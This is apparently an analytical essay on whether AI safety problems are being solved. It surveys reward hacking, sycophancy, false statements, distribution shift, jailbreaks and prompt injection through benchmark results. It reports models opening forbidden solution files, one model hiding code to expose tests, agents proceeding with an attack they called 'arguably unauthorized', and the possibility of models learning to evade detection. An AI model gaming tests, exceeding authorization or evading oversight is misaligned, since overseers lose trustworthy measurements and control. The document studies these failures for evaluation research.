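A reward is a formula that stands in for what the designer wants, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns it. Suppose a developer has a coding model attempt many tasks, keeps the attempts that pass some automatic tests, and trains the model to produce more like them. Honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time, while a shortcut that detects the tests and prints the expected answers passes 90 percent of the time. If the model takes the shortcut in 5 percent of its attempts, shortcuts make up 19 percent of the kept attempts. If each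 round of training makes the model take the shortcut as often as it appeared among the kept attempts, that share rises to 52 percent in the second round and 83 percent in the third. These figures are invented, but the process requires only that the shortcut pass more often than honest work and that the model sometimes find it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach. Bleach use normally goes along with cleaning, but the robot could also earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. In a real case, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test similar to the problem of a robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. An agent has to water tomatoes, but it can also step on a square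 that makes every tomato look watered. Both algorithms tested in this gridworld learned to earn high reward without doing the job well.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested planting weaknesses to see whether an agent would use them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) did this with 89 computing tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They added a folder called "admin" that held the reference solution and the tests, and a monitor recorded every time an agent opened those files. They ran each model with no warning, with a vague warning against unintended solutions, and with more specific prohibitions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model opened the files.

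| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. A note in the folder describes its contents, but the text Roth and colleagues print doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had found the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The second column is more worrying, because designers can't name a weakness they haven't found and so can usually give only a vague warning.

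Results also vary widely between tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ran from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two older tests. The models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks in one, where a model can pass only by violating the written specification, and on at most 2 percent in the other. By the 95 percent rule, reward hacking in these same models would count as solved on the second test and far from solved on the first. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise finds that a model's rate in one setting does not predict its rate in another.

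Cheating also makes measurements of ability unreliable. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the answer.

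METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because the exclusion removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Because estimates from the same attempts differ by a factor of 24, a record of any problem, whether or not it is labeled a safety problem, needs to include how cheating was scored.

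A falling rate of misbehaviour will not show that the problem is solved either. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because that suggests OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The 2016 agenda had already warned that a capable agent might recognise a planted weakness and choose not to exploit it.

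The best model in the table left the files alone in 77.3 percent of runs without a warning, so reward hacking is still an open problem. But it counts as worked around where designers know the weakness and can forbid it.

### Unsafe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict. A common method is to pick a random action some of the time, which does little harm in a video game but can destroy a helicopter. Amodei and colleagues point out that a little knowledge often makes the risk unnecessary. For example, someone who knows that tigers are dangerous can learn about them from a book rather than from a live tiger.

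One of the 2017 gridworlds shows how a learning algorithm can fail to account for the risks of its own exploration. The agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. One version of the algorithm evaluated each action by what the agent would actually do next, including the random moves, and learned to avoid the whisky. The other version assumed that the agent would act perfectly afterwards, so it learned to drink and scored worse.

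Engineers often deal with this by writing safety rules by hand. A helicopter can have a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalises this idea and still tests it on the 2017 gridworlds. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces unsafe actions with safer ones. The agent can then experiment freely, and in this study it explored at random half the time. But a shield prevents only the dangers it can detect. Amodei and colleagues had already objected that nobody could list every way an agent running a power grid might fail.

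Large language models mostly avoided the problem by learning a great deal from text before they act. When they do learn by trial and error, developers try to confine them. OpenAI describes sandboxes that restrict what code a model can run and whether it can affect anything outside. The agenda had recommended this approach under the name "bounded exploration". Confinement works as long as the boundary holds, and the July intrusion showed that the boundary sometimes fails. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, but training relies on the same kind of containment.

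A shield that detects every danger and always has a safe action to substitute prevents all harm, so the problem counts as worked around in small worlds. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for large models.

### Failure under changed conditions

Amodei and colleagues describe a model trained under one set of conditions and used under another. They ask that it usually still perform well and that it detect when it is performing badly. A cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings will mistranscribe noisy ones, often with high confidence.

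A standard remedy is to give training examples more weight if they resemble the new conditions. Each example's weight is

share of such examples in use ÷ share in training.

If noisy recordings make up 10 percent of the training data and 50 percent of what the system hears in use, each one counts five times. If they make up only 0.1 percent of the training data, each counts 500 times, and the result depends heavily on a handful of recordings. If the training data has no noisy recordings, weighting can't correct for the difference.

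Large models improved most on natural shifts, which are changes in the data that occur without anyone trying to cause a failure. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, an image model that learned from 400 million captioned pictures. They compared it with ResNet-101, an older model trained on a standard set of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The two models were equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP was more accurate on other kinds of picture.

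| Test images | ResNet-101, percent correct | CLIP, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |

Measured from the older model's score, CLIP closed at least half of the gap to 95 percent on all three kinds of unfamiliar picture, though barely half on sketches. Natural shifts therefore count as much reduced. But CLIP had presumably trained on many cartoons and sketches, since they are common on the internet. Part of the gain came from this familiarity, which doesn't help with conditions still missing from the training data.

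Other changes are harder to cover with more data. In the 2017 gridworlds, two algorithms trained for a million steps on crossing a world with lava. After the designers changed the layout, the algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes one part of a small world at a time, for instance by making the obstacles move. Opponents who search for the inputs a model handles worst pose a separate problem. The second half of the 2016 definition, a model's ability to recognize when it is performing badly, applies directly to models that state falsehoods with confidence.

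### Sycophancy and false statements

Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, first appeared on the safety lists after 2016. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that their largest models matched the user's stated opinion more than 90 percent of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so sycophancy is also a form of reward hacking in which the reward is approval.

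In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6. That is close to the pass mark, but OpenAI both wrote the test and trained the model. The same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on questions about users' own conduct and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often than people did, so a model can apparently stop agreeing with bad arguments and still approve of bad behaviour.

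The 2021 agenda included the problem of models making false statements, under honest output. That year, Stephanie Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions. The best model answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones.

Researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation in September 2025. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", guessing never loses points. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

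c ÷ (1 + c).

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, ranks o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

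The problem of false statements remains unsolved. Declining to answer more often makes a model safer to rely on, but it doesn't mean that the model knows more. Models also decline less reliably under difficult conditions. In Roig's test of long documents, every model's rate of invented answers was at least 10 percent at 200,000 tokens.

### Understanding an instruction and following it

The early worry that more powerful systems would follow badly worded orders literally has largely faded. The agents of 2016 could learn what people wanted only through a reward, so a designer who forgot to include the vase in the reward had no way to explain what she meant. Today a user can write "don't touch anything else in this folder", and a leading model will understand. Claude Code kept to the limits that Qu and colleagues spelled out. Three of the five models tested by Roth and colleagues never opened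 a folder after being told to stay out of it.

The usual reply is that understanding an instruction isn't the same as following it. The July intrusion is good evidence for this. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the intended scope, then added: "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." The agents went ahead with the attack. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the forbidden folder, but reasoned that running the programs in it might still be allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after a vague warning than after no warning.

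Some failures are less clear. When a model forwards one of Alice's two emails without asking, it may have ignored the instruction to ask, or it may not have noticed that the request was ambiguous. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research in which models made up plausible values for details that a user had left out. To distinguish ignoring the instruction from missing the ambiguity, a tester would have to ask the model separately whether the action was allowed and compare its answer with what it did. Success can be ambiguous too. Qu and colleagues suspect that an agent with a written list of permissions just matches its actions against the list and stops working out what the user would want.

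The reply is right about the danger, since an agent that knows it is exceeding its authority can do just as much damage as one that doesn't. But the reply is also a concession that conveying a plain instruction to a machine, once a real obstacle, no longer is one. If the researcher replaces "understanding" with "following" within a single entry, that entry stays open for as long as anyone can name a further requirement, much as compositional generalization stayed open when harder tests replaced earlier ones.

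The 2016 agenda has no separate heading for understanding instructions, and under the rules for drawing up the lists, the researcher can't add one now and count it as solved. She can only record that this part of the side-effects problem has ended. A list of five broad headings will therefore understate the progress made.

### The problem records

These are the records for the four problems from 2016.

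| Field | Side effects | Reward hacking | Unsafe exploration | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year named | 2016 at the latest | 2016 at the latest | Before 2016 | Before 2016 |
| Label date | 2016 | 2016 | 2016 | 2016 |
| Frozen test | 201 office tasks, 2026 | 89 computing tasks with planted answers, 2026 | Gridworlds, 2017; none for large models | Three sets of unfamiliar images |
| First and latest best scores | 85.5 percent finished without an unauthorised change; no later score | 77.3 percent of runs without opening the files; no later score | No comparable scores | 25.2–37.7 percent (ResNet-101) to 60.2–88.9 (CLIP, 2021) |
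| What remains | Unstated limits, ambiguous requests | Weaknesses that designers don't know about | Dangers nobody listed, sandboxes that leak | Conditions missing from the data, knowing when it is wrong |
| Outcome | Still open | Still open; worked around for known weaknesses | Worked around in small worlds; no score for large models | Natural shifts much reduced; the rest still open |
| Effort and commercial demand | Little work before 2016; strong demand now that companies use agents | Little work before 2016; strong demand, since cheating spoils training and tests | Large literature before 2016; demand from robotics and industry | Large literature before 2016; strong demand |
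| Opponent | No | No outsider, but training itself finds the weaknesses | No | Not for natural shifts |
| Moving target | In part, as agents gain access to more | In part, as abler models find more shortcuts | In part, as agents enter more complex settings | No, if the test conditions stay fixed |

The last column below covers the part of the side-effects problem that faded, so it does not count as a separate entry on the 2016 list.

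| Field | Sycophancy | False statements | Grasping plainly stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year named | 2022 at the latest | 2021 at the latest | 2016 at the latest, within side effects |
| Label date | 2022 at the latest | 2021 | No heading of its own |
| Frozen test | OpenAI's own prompts, 2025 | TruthfulQA, 2021; questions about missing facts, 2026 | Planted answers with the folder forbidden, 2026 |
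| First and latest best scores | 14.5 percent sycophantic replies to less than 6, both reported in 2025 | 58 percent truthful in 2021; at least 10 percent invented answers at 200,000 tokens in 2026 | 100 percent of runs obeyed, for three of five models |
| What remains | Approval of users' own conduct; independent confirmation | Long documents, guessing when unsure | Models that understand a limit and ignore it |
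| Outcome | Much reduced (provisional), then censored in 2025 | Still open | Solved for the best models (provisional) |
| Effort and commercial demand | Mixed: users complain about flattery but also reward it | Very strong demand | Very strong demand |
| Opponent | No | No | No |
| Moving target | No | No, if the questions stay fixed | No |

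## Which safety test scores rise with general ability

Models learned to understand plain instructions largely by getting better at language in general. If other safety problems also shrink as models improve, the label "safety" is a poor guide to which problems will last. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested whether models with greater general ability also score as safer on each of many safety benchmarks. Their study is the closest thing so far to a large-sample test of the label.

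### From a table of scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores wouldn't count for more. Then they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, and used each model's value on it as its ability score. The ability scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The component captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the rescaled scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on most.

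The last step was to rank the models by ability, rank them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 percent. Identical orders give 100 percent and reversed orders give −100. The result is the benchmark's capability correlation.

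Ren and colleagues found that the ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and they treat correlations below 40 percent as low. By these standards, scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely track ability.

The 67.5 percent yardstick is a little too low because it comes from comparing single benchmarks with each other, while the safety benchmarks are compared with a combined score, which is less noisy. The 12 ability benchmarks average 83 percent against the combined score, but that is slightly too high because each of them is part of the score.

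### Sorting the tests by what earns a good score

The table shows capability correlations in percent, with every test scored so that a higher score means a safer model. Base models have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants.

| What the model has to do | Test | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the right answer | QuALITY, questions on long passages | 88.8 | 90.5 |
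| | ETHICS, everyday moral judgements | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| | GPQA, graduate-level science | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Not know the right answer | WMDP, hazardous knowledge in three fields | −81.1 to −87.5 | −88.4 to −92.5 |
| Not echo the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Not fulfil a harmful request | HarmBench, plain requests | −18.2 | −65.5 |
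| | HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 | −79.2 |
| | HarmBench with GCG, which adds a computer-generated string | −28.4 | −61.5 |

The sycophancy and WMDP tests use fixed question sets, but their scores do not rise with general ability. The jailbreak tests did not use live attacks, since Ren and colleagues reused existing attack prompts instead of developing new ones against each model. Scores on plain harmful requests also correlate negatively with ability, so an attacker cannot be the whole explanation for scores that fall as ability rises.

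A better predictor is whether the test rewards knowing the right answer. TruthfulQA does, and its scores correlate with the ability score as closely as those of GSM8K (80.7 percent), a mathematics benchmark that is part of the ability score. On WMDP, right answers count against the model. If they were rewarded instead, the same responses would give correlations of about +81 to +88 percent, like those of an ability benchmark. Sycophancy scores depend on whose opinion a model endorses, which knowledge alone doesn't determine.

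Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowing what is ethical and tending to act on it. Scores on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of what is ethical, have a correlation of 82.2 percent with general ability. The correlation is −49.9 percent for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records how much harm an agent does. The researchers warn, however, against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlations.

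The negative figures for jailbreaks are also uncertain. With 26 models, the approximate 95 percent intervals are −63 to +8 percent for the human jailbreaks and −60 to +12 percent for GCG. Eight of the 26 models are versions of Qwen 1.5 in different sizes, so the true uncertainty is larger. The data support the claim that resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with ability as TruthfulQA scores did (62 to 91 percent), but they are too uncertain to show that it fell.

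Base models show a much stronger negative relation, presumably because they have never learned to refuse, so the weaker ones pass only when they fail to produce anything usable. Chat training weakened the relation, which suggests that it depends on how developers train a model as well as on its ability.

### One label, opposite results

ImageNet-A and projected gradient descent (PGD) are both labeled tests of adversarial robustness for image models. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that are hard for models to classify. In the PGD test, an algorithm repeatedly makes tiny changes to a photograph's pixels to raise the model's error. Ren and colleagues measure general ability by accuracy on the standard ImageNet photographs, and report that it has a correlation of 97.9 percent with scores on ImageNet-A and −41.8 percent with scores on the PGD test.

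Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of models. The ImageNet-A figure uses ordinary image models. For PGD, 52 of the models were versions of only four network designs, and nearly all were trained to withstand attacks of various strengths. Such training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs somewhat, so comparing models trained at different strengths will tend to produce a negative correlation. The two tests measure different things, but to estimate fairly how different they are, we would need to run both on the same models.

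Calibration gives a cleaner example, because there the models and questions stay the same and only the scoring rule changes. With the Brier score, the correlation between calibration and accuracy is 95.5 percent for chat models. With root mean square calibration error, it is 20.1 percent. If a model is right a share p of the time when it reports confidence c, its expected Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

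and lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, while another is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score. Calibration error uses only the first term and treats them as equal. A researcher could therefore record calibration as a problem that scale is solving or as one that scale barely affects, depending on which rule she picked.

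### From correlation to persistence

A capability correlation describes models at one date, and the models tested here were openly available and dated from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o was already clearly ahead of all of them. The correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so a test's scores can correlate strongly with ability even when the best model is far below the 95 percent pass mark.

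The relation can also change within a few years. In 2021, larger models tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. By 2024, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and training compute was 83.1 percent, although that figure comes from a multiple-choice version with example questions in the prompt. A strongly negative correlation doesn't mean a problem will last. It reflects what tends to accompany greater ability under the training methods of the time and doesn't measure what targeted work can achieve. Sycophancy had such a correlation, but in 2025, after working on the problem directly, OpenAI reported less than half as many sycophantic replies on its own test.

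Ren and colleagues found that some failures labeled as safety problems shrink as models improve and others don't. Their results don't show whether safety problems persist more often than other machine learning problems, mainly because the study had no matched set of problems from outside AI safety. The ability benchmarks can't serve as that comparison because they are used to calculate the ability score. Later surveys may be harder to interpret if researchers follow the study's advice to concentrate on problems that scale doesn't solve.

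### Newer models

In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 17 ability and 39 safety benchmarks on 53 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. The study is only a partial replication because they compared the benchmarks in pairs instead of calculating one ability score.

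Much of the pattern held. Ethics tests still resembled ability tests, in that a single underlying trait predicted models' answers on an ethics benchmark and an ability benchmark about as well as on two ability benchmarks. Scores on tests of privacy and of unsafe behaviour, a group that includes WMDP and sycophancy, correlated strongly and negatively with ability. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

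Desai and colleagues also found direct support for sorting tests by how they are built. They grouped benchmarks by concept, such as refusal or reasoning, and by format: multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by an AI model. When they used both groupings to predict how closely two benchmarks agree, format had twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). One multiple-choice refusal test produced model rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the refusal tests graded by an AI model.

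Refusals can distort the results too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The model would therefore look safe on the test even if it had that knowledge.

The correlation between general ability and resistance to jailbreaks may have changed from negative to positive. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured ability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The correlation between ability and resistance to three published jailbreak templates was +8 percent among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +34 percent (interval +3 to +60) in an enlarged set of 41 models. The prompts differ from those in the 2024 study, and developers have had years to train against published templates, so these results are not evidence about an attacker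 who adapts to each model. But they are evidence against a general rule that more capable models are easier to jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues also found that models of similar ability from different developers differed in safety, which again points to training choices. In their results for R-Judge, a test in which a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, the correlation with general ability depended on the metric, as it did for calibration. The official score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. F1 correlated with MMLU at +76 percent, while the share of safe records correctly cleared correlated at only +16 percent. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models.

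Correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. Two of the study's safety measures had a correlation of −64 percent across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +2 percent across 18 models. About a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 50 percent, positive or negative.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily agents turn to dangerous behaviour. It measures a model's ability by its rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between that rating and safety. Ren and colleagues had classed LMArena as an alignment benchmark and found a 62.1 percent correlation between its ratings and ability.

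### Adding forgetting and long inputs

To add long inputs to the table, a researcher would only need to run NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens on the models that took the safety tests and correlate their scores with general ability. QuALITY's 88.8 percent correlation suggests that this correlation would also be high, but QuALITY's passages are much shorter than 32,000 tokens.

A researcher testing how well models handle long inputs would have to choose between measuring accuracy on long inputs and measuring the share of short-input accuracy that a model keeps on them. Accuracy alone, like the Brier score, partly reflects general ability, since a model that answers questions badly on short inputs will also do badly on long ones.

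Forgetting takes more work to measure because it depends on a training run as well as on the model. The researcher would fine-tune every model on the same new material until each had improved by a similar amount, then measure how much each had lost on older tests that don't count toward the ability score. She would also need access to the weights, which rules out most of the leading commercial models.

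The scoring rule could reverse the result here as well. Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent, and a weak model falls from 30 to 26 percent while a strong one falls from 85 to 73. The strong model has lost three times as many points, so forgetting seems to grow with ability. But the strong model has kept 80 percent of the points it had above the guessing level, and the weak one has kept only 20 percent.

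With these columns added, the researcher could compare safety-labelled and unclaimed problems on the same models, separating tests with right answers from tests of what a model tends to do. She should also check whether the tests whose scores correlated most strongly with general ability in 2024 have since reached the pass mark more often than the others. If they haven't, that correlation is a poor predictor of how long a problem will last.

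## Problems defined by an opponent

Ren and colleagues could compare jailbreak resistance across 26 models because they reused stored attacks, but a real attacker isn't limited to a stored list. The same is true of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In problems like these, an opponent chooses the input to make the system fail, which changes what a test has to measure and how long the problem appears to last.

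### Average error and worst-case error

Let L(x) be 1 if a model fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(x) be the share of ordinary use that x makes up. Then

average error = Σ P(x) × L(x)

worst-case error = the largest L(x) among the inputs an opponent may choose

Each failure adds to the average error in proportion to how often it occurs in ordinary use, so the average falls towards zero as developers remove the common failures. The worst-case error stays at 100 percent until they have removed every failure.

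Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. It would almost certainly get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 random inputs. But an opponent who has found one failing input can make the model fail every time by resubmitting it. If the developers remove 99.9 percent of the failures, the average error rate drops to one in a billion, but an opponent who finds one of the remaining failures still succeeds every time.

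The repair makes the search for a failing input longer. An opponent who guessed at random would need about a million tries before the repair and a billion after it, but skilled opponents don't guess at random. Testers face the same search. They can estimate an average from a sample, but if they find no failing input, they can't tell whether none exists or they didn't search well enough.

### Small changes to images

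In 2013 researchers found that deep networks misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. A simplified network shows how this can happen. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of those numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise shifts each number up or down by 3 percent of its range, the shifts mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by 0.017. An opponent who knows the weights can make all the shifts push the score the same way, which moves it by 0.92, about 55 times as far. Researchers still don't fully understand why real networks, which are more complicated, are so vulnerable.

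The leaderboard RobustBench has a fixed test for this problem. The opponent may change each number in a picture by at most 8/255 of its range, and a set of four attack programs called AutoAttack searches for a change that fools the model. The score is the share of pictures the model still classifies correctly. A baseline model from 2020 scored 43.21 percent, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). The best score was 71.07 percent in an older copy of the leaderboard, printed in *Initial Query* on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, and 75.28 percent in the version used in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

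The score of 75.28 percent is more than halfway from 43.21 to the pass mark of 95, so the problem counts as much reduced. The model with that score could not have passed even with a perfect defence, because it classifies only 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and the opponent may leave a picture unaltered. The best undefended model scores 99.5 percent on unaltered pictures. Bunzel also compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found that the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.59 points on average. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and more classes, 30 defended models averaged 46.69 percent under attack, although the opponent could shift each number only half as far.

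None of the 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 category is from after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have moved on to language models, so a researcher should record how much effort is going into a problem along with the score.

An AutoAttack score is also only an upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, because a better attack could lower it. RobustBench separately lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. In FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, faults in the test often hid successes. A weak search for attacks does the opposite by making an unsolved problem look solved.

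Safety agendas did not list the problem under its own heading until 2021, so only about five of its 13 years can count as time that a safety-labelled problem has gone unsolved.

### The larger problem of language models

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small image changes a "toy" problem and point out that it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that language models have made adversarial problems harder. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

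Part of their case is that attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label. "Harmful" text has no such formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Image attacks are limited to small changes because turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog is not an interesting attack. But a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so every possible prompt is a legitimate attack.

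The lack of a limit also makes defences harder to build. For pictures, a program can calculate which change to each pixel does the most damage, and developers can train the network on the results. Such calculations are much less effective for text, because words can't be adjusted smoothly as pixel values can. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than programs did, so developers mostly trained their models against attacks they already knew about.

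Testers have trouble scoring the results. They often use another AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack may fool the judge as well. A defence that uses the same judge as a filter is guaranteed a perfect score, and so is a useless model that refuses everything. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a team repeating a test may be testing a different system.

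The paper includes several replies to its own argument. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures, because some outputs are wrong in every context and the model never has to judge when they are appropriate. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, so it is still hard to specify what the model must never output. Another reply is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. If so, researchers replaced a narrow problem with a much wider one and kept the name, as they did with compositional generalization. The two problems then need separate entries, and the years spent on pictures shouldn't count towards the age of the jailbreak problem.

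### Jailbreaks and prompt injection on record

The UK government's AI Security Institute gives the main official figures on jailbreaks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, for every system it tested, so there had been no progress by the worst-case standard.

However, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart. An already public attack worked on the first system, while the second required a new one. This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological requests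 and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones.

This unevenness suggests that the problems persist partly because of neglect. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them, and found that models' general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the attacker's preparation. The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in the existing test succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers then designed attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on another set, where the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time.

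CAISI also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the chance evidently differed between tasks. Repetition helps an attacker only on tasks where an attack sometimes works. The average would be 80 percent if, for example, repeated attacks always succeeded eventually on four of the tasks and never on the fifth.

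In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises the results, which appear in full in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). At least one success against every model is weak evidence about how strong any of them was. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model with a 99.99 percent chance of resisting each one independently would still have had an 85 percent chance of being hijacked at least once. The rates at which models were hijacked are more informative, and they differed sharply. Attacks that beat the stronger models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

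More recent figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan (2026) launched in December 2026 and says it funds itself. The company hosted the competition and also tests models privately for AI developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time.

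Gemini's result is above the 95 percent pass mark, but only because the test stops at 15 attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attacks would be about 79 percent. The true figure could be lower, since attacks on some tasks may never succeed, or higher, since attackers learn from their failures. Whether prompt injection counts as solved therefore depends on how many attempts the rule allows.

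### Opponents without the safety label

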